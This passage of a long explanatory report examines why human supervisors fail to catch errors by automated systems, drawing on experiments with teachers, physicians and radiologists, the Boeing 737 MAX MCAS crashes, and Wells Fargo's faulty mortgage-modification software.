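For harsh errors, grades ended up 0.30 points further from fair under the AI label than under the colleague label, a 22% increase. This estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient errors, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors.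 Under both labels, lenient grades ended up further from fair than harsh ones, so teachers were not especially good at removing undeserved points.

It is unclear why the AI label mattered for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. They also estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect, and explain this by saying that teachers credited the harsh AI with more competence than the harsh colleague. These two descriptions of the same ratings seem to contradict each other. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, repeats both, quoting Megalokonomou on the teachers' low opinion of the AI and then attributing their deference to its perceived ability. The teachers also gave these ratings after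 grading, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the analysis suggestive.

The effect of the label doesn't depend on that explanation. Every teacher had a list that showed how many answers were correct, so they could find the harsh error with a little counting. At least some of the teachers must have been less willing to check or correct the grade because an AI had supposedly given it. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the comparisons between groups are too imprecise to show much about who is most at risk.

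### When the evidence contradicts the algorithm

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians the chance to learn from patient outcomes that an AI was wrong. Each physician saw sixty fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labeled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

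The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. For every 30 patients in the second group, this difference in treatment meant about ten fewer doses and therefore about five fewer recoveries. With real patients, this would have been a systematic bias that the supervisors had ample opportunity to discover.

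In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

Following the label distorted the evidence that the physicians collected. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the thirty "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. In the second, the average physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, but treated only 11 of the others and saw about eight recover. The "highly sensitive" patients can seem to respond better because twice as many recovered, even though the recovery rate was about the same in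 both groups. This suggests a fifth mechanism, alongside vigilance, anchoring, self-doubt and loss of skill, that would affect even an attentive and confident supervisor.

It was reasonable for the physicians to start by following the labels, because they had little other information. They saw no medical histories, and the instructions did not describe the AI as experimental. Their general attitude toward AI, measured in the first experiment, did not significantly affect how they treated patients, so it is doubtful that hiring skeptics would solve the problem.

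Supervisors don't reliably catch the biggest errors either. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them university students, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favorite subject, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The 184 participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 64% of the time when the error was relatively small, but only 60% when it was among the largest quarter, at least 26 percentiles off. They also made smaller adjustments to the large errors, averaging 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3. Overall, they were slightly less accurate than participants who had to accept the recommendations unchanged, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

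This failure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the participants had no more information than the model did. The model is badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than the profile suggests, which by definition can't be predicted from the profile. Most of the large errors were therefore probably mispredictions that even a careful supervisor could not have found in the file. This doesn't explain why people corrected large errors less often than small ones. Part of the reason may be that participants were also less likely to adjust very high and very low recommendations. The pattern was the same whether the advice came from the model or from a person, so deference to machines can't explain it.

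### Loss of skill

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of automated industrial plants gradually lose their skills. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators need practice to keep their skills, and automation takes it away. They may then have to handle an unusual emergency with less recent experience than they had before automation. Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it.

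Her paper reported no experiment, and a single laboratory session can't test its argument. The participants who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer lost no unassisted accuracy over forty recordings, so the misses in that experiment must have another cause. Some longer-term evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), in which doctors worked without AI before and after a period of using it routinely. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because the patients or the workload may also have changed.

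A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Their apparent lasting gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors performed the examinations.

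This doesn't refute Bainbridge. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. The doctors had used it for an average of only about 130 examinations each. Several years of routine use could have a different effect, and so could a system that takes over the whole task instead of highlighting spots on a screen.

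### Experts who give the AI too little weight

Radiologists in a much larger experiment made nearly the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) hired 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes without. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average view of five specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them but did not become more accurate on average.

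Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's estimate helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but hurt their performance when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt the performance of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule. Such a person multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate, as the lender's reviewer should with the evidence in a file. The ratio must account for what the radiologist already knows, because the radiologist's judgment and the AI's estimate are based on the same X-ray.

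Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and considers disease and health equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Taken alone, the AI's estimate has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the estimate is based on something the radiologist missed, the odds of disease rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But if it is based mostly on the same shadow, it adds little, and the proper ratio might be only 1.5, which makes the probability 60%.

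Now suppose the radiologist gives the AI half the weight it deserves, which in this type of model means taking the square root of the ratio, and also ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and the shadow. The ratio is then 2 in both situations, so the radiologist arrives at 67% each time. This is too low when the AI has found something new and too high when it has only repeated what the radiologist already saw. The same two mistakes therefore lead the radiologist to rely on the AI too little in the first situation and too much in the second.

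These numbers are invented, but a model with both mistakes best described the radiologists' actual estimates. Agarwal and colleagues also show mathematically that giving advice too little weight, by itself, only reduces the benefit of good advice. In their model, advice can make someone worse off only if the person ignores the overlap. A loan officer is particularly at risk of this when reading a score calculated from the same faulty file and taking it as independent confirmation.

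### How both mistakes can be real

Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Anyone who can't perfectly tell wrong outputs from correct ones will do some of each. In the heart-sound experiment, participants rejected at least a tenth of the correct recommendations in the first block and accepted 42% of the wrong ones in the last. The 2023 mammogram experiment is known mainly as evidence of automation bias, but the radiologists in it also chose the wrong category for about one in five of the mammograms for which the AI had suggested the right one.

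An experiment's design partly determines which mistakes it can reveal. The Greek teachers saw only one grade, and it was always wrong, so none of them could reject a correct one. The physicians with the fictitious drug never saw a useful label. Such experiments can show that people accept bad advice, but not how often the same people would ignore good advice. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the AI was better than most of the participants, so they stood to make more errors by ignoring it than by following it.

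Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (corrected for small samples), but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

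In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate on their own, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

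If so, a typical employee is least able to improve on an algorithm when it is more accurate than the staff, which is often why organizations adopt one. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and this problem should become more common as AI becomes more accurate than people at more tasks. But as the lending example showed, a supervisor who adds many small mistakes may still be worth having if she prevents a few very harmful ones, and most of these experiments counted all mistakes equally.

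A reanalysis of the same studies by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found somewhat more hopeful results. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. Without such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17. With feedback they did better, by 0.12, although neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its outputs, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Only the loss clearly differed from zero.

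None of those studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. The physicians in the fictitious-drug experiment received feedback after every patient and still failed to learn that the labels were meaningless. But they saw only the results of their own choices, so they never learned whether an untreated patient would have recovered with the drug. Most supervisors get similarly limited feedback or less, such as a loan officer who confirms a refusal and usually never finds out whether it was a mistake.

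## Why could pilots not stop faulty flight software in time?

Pilots get faster feedback than loan officers because a serious flight software error moves the aircraft, and the crew usually feels it within seconds. Pilots also train for emergencies, and their own lives depend on correcting the error. Even so, 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019, after software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Both crews noticed almost at once that something was wrong. One crew never identified the problem, and the other found the right remedy but couldn't make it work.

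### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and found in tests that they would change how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Under US rules, the controls must not become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added MCAS to meet that requirement, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the first crash. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

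MCAS worked in four steps:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the two vanes, the one connected to whichever flight control computer was in charge of that flight.
2. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.
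3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel, which also reset MCAS.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

MCAS would return the stabilizer to its original position once the nose dropped and an accurate vane's reading fell. But if the vane always read too high, the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Boeing assumed that pilots would undo the whole movement each time, and anything they left uncorrected accumulated. A single activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, so if a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer could be 3 degrees too far nose-down after three rounds. Pulling back on the control column moves only the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabilizer, which can't hold the nose up once the stabilizer has moved too far.

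Boeing also removed a protection that 737 pilots were used to. On earlier models, pulling back on the column stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. The crew could still switch off the stabilizer's electric motor with either of two switches between the seats and then move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. This was the standard procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", and 737 pilots had to know it from memory. But the flight manual and pilot training included nothing about MCAS.

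Boeing's safety assessment relied heavily on the pilots. Boeing rated a false activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out the detailed analyses that KNKT thinks could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Its simulator tests covered the 0.6-degree limit that applied at high speed, but not the 2.5-degree limit at low speed or the false warnings that a bad vane sets off elsewhere in the cockpit. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to undo each one.

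### The crew that landed

On October 28, 2018, the newly fitted left vane on a Lion Air MAX in Bali read about 21 degrees too high. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the measured values. That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as Flight 043, with 182 passengers.

The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the aircraft took off and stayed on for 96 minutes. A message showed that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared both displays with a standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. An off-duty Lion Air pilot in the spare cockpit seat then warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had lowered the nose three times, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed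 that the stabilizer was moving by itself, treated it as a runaway and switched off its motor. When he switched the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose went down almost immediately, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

KNKT estimated that the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem. The remedy for a runaway stabilizer is the same whatever the cause, so they did not need to identify it. The captain later reported that the speed trim system, the older software that MCAS extended, had been "running to the wrong direction", probably because of the difference in airspeed.

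That partial understanding was enough for one flight, but it did little to protect the next crew. In the aircraft's log, the captain recorded the disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light about the feel of the controls, but he left out the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer. Somebody returned the switches to normal after landing. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft after the system passed its test. The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which the airline's safety department acknowledged at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

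One more warning might have stopped this sequence of events. Boeing had designed every MAX to display a message when the two vanes disagreed, but a software fault made the message appear only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. KNKT concludes that the crew would most likely have logged the message had it appeared, and that the log entry would have led the engineer to check the vane's readings.

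### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the airspeed warning followed nine seconds later. The crew noticed a problem immediately, but the symptoms suggested a fault in the airspeed instruments, so the captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed.

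MCAS could not act until the flaps were up. At 6:22:33 the crew finished raising them, and MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to come out again and trimmed the nose up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, though nobody on board knew that. Nearly three minutes later the crew raised them again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why.

Between 6:25:27 and 6:30:38, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times. The captain trimmed it back up each time, about every fifteen seconds, without identifying the source of the error. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the airspeed checklist, which he found 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for the memorized steps. It was the wrong checklist for the stabilizer, and it would not have confirmed the airspeed fault either, because it required the airspeed readings to differ by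 more than 20 knots and theirs differed by about 15. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the flight had a control problem, gave it eight new headings.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline records no explanation from the captain of how much he had been trimming. He had mostly kept the stabilizer reading between 5 and 6, and lower readings mean more nose-down. The table shows what happened after the handover.

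| MCAS activation | Nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up trim in response | Stabilizer reading after the activation | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

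In total, the first officer applied 10 seconds of nose-up trim against 23 seconds of nose-down movement. He twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging a safe altitude with the controller, replied that it was OK. The recording ends at 6:31:55, about a minute after the first officer took control, and everyone on board died.

The main failure was that neither pilot recognized the problem as a runaway stabilizer. The captain's skill may have hidden it, because he kept the aircraft roughly level by undoing each movement. Boeing had expected a runaway to be continuous, but this one stopped whenever he pressed the switch.

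### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more than the Lion Air crew had. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for an uncommanded stabilizer movement, and Ethiopian Airlines distributed them. But regulators did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

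Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 8:38 a.m. on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board. Shortly afterwards, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report published that April, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right vane showed 15.3, and the left stick shaker activated. At 8:40:00, just after the autopilot disconnected, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, changing its reading from 4.6 to 2.1. The captain trimmed the nose up only slightly before MCAS acted again. At 8:40:35, after another nose-up correction, the first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed.

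The pilots had noticed the error, identified the right emergency and applied the remedy within about 35 seconds of the first MCAS command. But the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, far more nose-down than at the start, and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the aircraft accelerated, the air pressed harder on the tail, and the first officer couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand.

For more than two minutes, the crew pulled on the column to hold the nose up. At 8:43:11 the recorder shows two brief nose-up movements from the electric switches, so somebody had probably turned the motor back on, which also let MCAS move the stabilizer again. MCAS acted about five seconds after the crew last pressed the switches, and the aircraft dived into the ground at about 8:44, killing everyone on board.

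The crew could have handled the last step better. They switched off the motor with the stabilizer still far out of position, and they never reduced power. Boeing's instructions included a note that pilots "can" use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching off the motor. But this was not a numbered step, and the pilots had to recall it while a stick shaker was warning them of a stall. A pilot who believes that warning has good reason to keep the power on.

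### A cut in power that looked normal

Ten years earlier, a crew had failed to notice an error until it was almost too late to correct. Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, an older Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam on February 25, 2009, with 135 people on board. At about 1,950 feet, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet. The autothrottle used that altimeter even though the right one was working, and it reduced the engines to idle as though the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on its descent path, and the speed fell.

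The three pilots in the cockpit had several clues, including the falling airspeed and the word "RETARD" on their displays. But the Dutch Safety Board's investigation found that the error had looked like a normal part of the approach. The aircraft had joined the descent path from above, so the pilots expected the engines to be at idle for a while. They were also late with the landing checklist. The aircraft was not stable at 1,000 feet, so the airline's procedures required them to abandon the landing, but they continued.

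The stick shaker activated at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back to idle as the captain took over. The engines reached full power about nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft had already stalled. It hit a field short of the runway, and nine people died. Most of the time available for a correction had passed before anyone noticed the fall in speed.

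Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. This case is different because the autopilot disconnected itself when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew then stalled the aircraft while flying by hand.

### Would better pilots have coped?

Investigators of the MAX crashes agree that a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, but the extent of the pilots' contribution is disputed. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency.

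The Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to the software. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their final report of December 2022, whose statement of probable cause begins with "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" and does not include the crew's performance. The investigators had already concluded in an interim report that Boeing's training course on the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s was inadequate.

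The US National Transportation Safety Board considered the Ethiopian investigators' explanation incomplete. It normally leaves publication to the country leading an investigation, but it released its own comments because the Ethiopians had left them out (NTSB, 2022). The board accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that proper handling by the pilots "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". It wanted the probable cause to mention their use of trim and thrust, and it faulted the airline for not preparing its crews to follow Boeing's instructions. A month later, it objected to several more of the Ethiopian findings (NTSB, 2023). France's investigators also wanted a deeper examination of the crew's actions, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*.

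These comments do not clear Boeing, which the same US board had criticized in September 2019 for testing how pilots responded to MCAS without the other alerts that a failed sensor would produce. The board also recommended that regulators require more realistic assumptions.

 

Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the board, also has a mixed view. He says in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that MCAS undoubtedly played a major role and that Boeing deserved the criticism.

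In their final report, published in September 2020, the House committee's majority staff put most of the blame on Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They criticized the reliance on one sensor and said Boeing had a financial motive for avoiding simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed any. They also found that Boeing had evidence against its own assumptions about crew performance. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic".

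Flight 043 is the best evidence that a crew could cope with the faulty software, since its pilots landed safely without knowing anything about MCAS. The first officer of Flight 610 had misidentified checklists in training, and the first officer of Flight 302 had only 361 hours of flying experience. James Albright, a pilot who writes about safety, warns that blaming the design may obscure the need for better training (Albright, 2019). His concern is reasonable, because longer presses of a thumb switch might have saved Flight 610.

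Flight 043's crew had the help of a third pilot, who noticed the dive, but still needed minutes where Boeing had allowed seconds. The Ethiopian crew reached the cutout switches much sooner and still crashed. The Lion Air pilots each had more than 5,000 flying hours. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, tried the scenario in a simulator. He told Congress in June 2019 that even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews might run out of time, and that the crashes "should never have happened" (CBS News, *Captain Sullenberger tells Congress, Boeing 737 Max crashes "should never have happened"*).

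The pilots' reflexes were not especially slow. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, well within the three seconds that Boeing had assumed. Pulling back would have stopped the stabilizer on an earlier 737, but on the MAX it kept moving, and he did not use the trim switch for about ten seconds.

Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 list 26 earlier 737s on which the stick shaker, a stall warning, activated during or soon after takeoff. Eighteen crews turned back, three diverted, four continued to their destinations, and one crew's decision is unknown. This suggests that ordinary crews can manage a stall warning when software isn't also pushing the nose down. The evidence is weak, though, because the list omits Flight 610 and so may cover only aircraft that landed.

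The design would have been unacceptable even with better pilots, though they would probably have improved the odds. If training had raised a crew's chance of coping to 90%, the chance of at least one crash over three flights with a false activation would still have been 27%. The certification rules require any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be "extremely improbable". Focusing on the crew can turn pilots into a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a system they only partly controlled, but ignoring their actions would discard lessons that could help the next crew.

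### What Boeing and regulators changed

Flightradar24 notes that regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, and the FAA allowed it to return in November 2020. MCAS now compares both vanes and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column. The alert that the vanes differ now works on every MAX. Pilots must also practice in a simulator, including with a runaway stabilizer.

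The software changes matter most because they leave the crew much less to correct. Two vanes can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so pilots still lose MCAS when a vane fails and may still get a false stall warning. Congress therefore required in 2022 an additional computed estimate of the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false warnings. New legal requirements after the crashes considerably delayed the smallest model, the MAX 7, which the FAA certified in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

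### The go-around fault of 2026

In September 2026, the FAA began reviewing a different software fault on the MAX. It can occur when a crew abandons a precision approach and climbs away, called a go-around, and then changes the programmed flight plan. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, the aircraft may then drop out of vertical navigation, the mode that follows programmed altitude and speed limits. The pilots have to manage those limits themselves.

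WestJet first encountered the fault in November 2024. Three months later, Boeing concluded that it was not a safety issue, but Boeing opened a formal review after airlines sent more information. On October 2, 2026, an FAA board also found no safety risk. The FAA reasoned that pilots keep full control and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). Ryan adds that the fault increases the crew's workload during a critical phase of flight.

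The finding is plausible because this fault removes assistance, whereas MCAS counteracted the pilots' inputs. Still, a clear indication helps only if the crew notices it, and in Amsterdam three pilots missed a correct label on their displays during a busy approach. A crew that missed the mode change could climb through an altitude limit, but it would still have working controls and instruments to recover.

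Some airlines have been more cautious than the regulator. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US carriers had avoided the newer software for years because of this and other glitches, and kept using a version from nearly a decade ago. Southwest and United told Boeing they would not accept new aircraft with the affected versions. Boeing expected to release a permanent fix in 2028 but said it was trying to release it sooner.

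## How do wrong credit decisions get past a lender's staff?

At many banks, software approves or rejects the clear loan applications by itself and passes only the doubtful ones to someone with the authority to decide. The employee who meets the applicant often can't change the software's decision, and the file may never reach anyone who can.

### From application to decision

Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin interviewed bank staff and other experts about how lending decisions work in practice. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a typical process:

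1. The bank collects data on the applicant's income, debts, credit history and past repayments. An outside credit bureau, such as Germany's Schufa, usually makes the first assessment and supplies a score.
2. The bank feeds the score into its own model, which estimates the risk of default.
3. The model compares that risk with fixed cut-offs. A green light approves the application and a red light refuses it.
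4. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision.

Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules, and banks do not yet use adaptive AI widely for this purpose.

Front-desk staff can see the score and help applicants avoid mistakes on the form, but they have no authority to change a clear green or red result. Risk analysts can depart from the software's assessment, but they mainly see the yellow cases. Neither group can correct the bureau's records.

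Exceptions do happen. René Stephan, who advises business customers, told the researchers about parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. He mentioned them to a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. The parents benefited because Stephan asked, and another adviser might have accepted the software's answer.

The width of the yellow band limits how many errors an analyst can catch, because she sees only the applications that fall within it. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and its software gets 300 of them wrong, but only 120 of those errors fall in the yellow band. An analyst who catches 60% of the errors she sees will correct 72, or 24% of all 300. Even an analyst who caught every error she saw would correct only 40% of the total.

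A yellow light also means only that the estimate is close to a cut-off, not that the file is unreliable. Suppose Pell's lender refers every applicant with an estimated chance of repaying between 85% and 92% to an analyst. At 86%, Pell would be referred, and the analyst might notice that she has already paid off the car loan. If the bureau had wrongly listed two old loans instead of one, her estimate might have dropped to 78%, and the software would have refused her without any review. A larger error in the data can therefore make human review less likely.

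HIIG found that some employees were unsure whether their bank's software used fixed rules or AI, and that nobody had a complete overview of the process. It warns that employees who don't understand the software may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. HIIG still considers human judgment indispensable for unusual cases, but acknowledges that employees bring their own prejudices to them. Its interviews can show how errors might get through, but not how often they do.

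### Wrong refusals at Wells Fargo

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government's Home Affordable Modification Program required mortgage companies to offer easier terms to struggling borrowers who met certain conditions. The new terms typically reduced the monthly payment to 31% of the borrower's income. Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, used its own software to decide who qualified.

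The software overstated the attorneys' fees for a foreclosure when calculating who qualified, which made some borrowers appear not to qualify. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* (2018), a page by Gibbs Law Group, lawyers for the borrowers, reproduces the bank's explanation to investors. The bank never charged anyone the inflated fees, so borrowers could not have spotted them on a bill.

A simplified version of the test shows why the refusals would have looked ordinary. Let C be a borrower's true costs and L the highest amount that still qualifies. If the software adds an error e, it wrongly refuses only the borrowers for whom

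L − e < C ≤ L

Suppose the limit on a borrower's costs is $30,000 and an error adds $2,000 to them. A borrower with costs of $29,000 wrongly loses the modification, while one with costs of $20,000 still qualifies and one with costs of $35,000 would have failed anyway. The real test was more complicated, but any such error harms people near the cut-off, where employees expect to see some refusals.

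The count of victims grew as the bank and its regulators investigated further.

| Date of the count | Who reported it | Borrowers wrongly refused | Homes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Wells Fargo | About 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018 | Wells Fargo | About 870 | About 545 |
| December 2022 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | About 3,200 accounts with incorrect outcomes | Included, but not counted separately |

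Fortune (2018) and many later accounts give the November figures, which the bank said were subject to final validation. The larger number comes from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the federal consumer finance regulator. That number may cover more kinds of mistakes, because it counts every incorrect decision about alternatives to foreclosure that the fault caused. It seems safest to treat 870 refusals and 545 foreclosures as the bank's early estimate rather than the final total.

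All of these borrowers were entitled to easier terms, and the bank's refusal took away a chance to keep their homes. Some would probably have defaulted even on those terms, and a bank spokesman, Tom Goyda, told CPA Practice Advisor (2018) that the link between refusal and foreclosure was not completely clear for the first 400 foreclosures. Nobody can now establish which borrowers would have kept their homes.

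An employee handling individual cases had little chance of noticing a pattern. The bank's estimate of 870 refusals covers just over eight years, or about two a week across the whole company. Even the CFPB's figure of 3,200 accounts works out to only about eight a week.

According to the CFPB, the bank became aware of the fault in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not stop borrowers from getting modifications. The bank tried to correct the fees anyway, then discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. In its own filing, the bank dates its correction of one error to October 2015 and its new controls for related errors to April 2018. On these dates, the fault went unnoticed for about three and a half years, not the eight that people often cite. For more than four years after that, the bank knew something was wrong but either misjudged the consequences or failed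 to fix it completely.

A reviewer could plausibly have decided that the fault was harmless. If it changed the answer for one application in 200, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong refusals about 61% of the time. To test this reliably, the bank needed to correct the fees and rerun every past application. If it had done that in 2013, it could have stopped some of the foreclosures.

In its *Consent Order* (2021), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that Wells Fargo had failed to detect wrong decisions in time because its controls and independent oversight were inadequate. It also found that internal auditors had not examined every aspect of the problems the bank already knew about. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC ordered the bank to test its tools after every change to make sure the change had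 worked as intended, a check that the failed correction needed. The OCC (2021) also imposed a $250 million penalty. It ended the order in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order* (2025).

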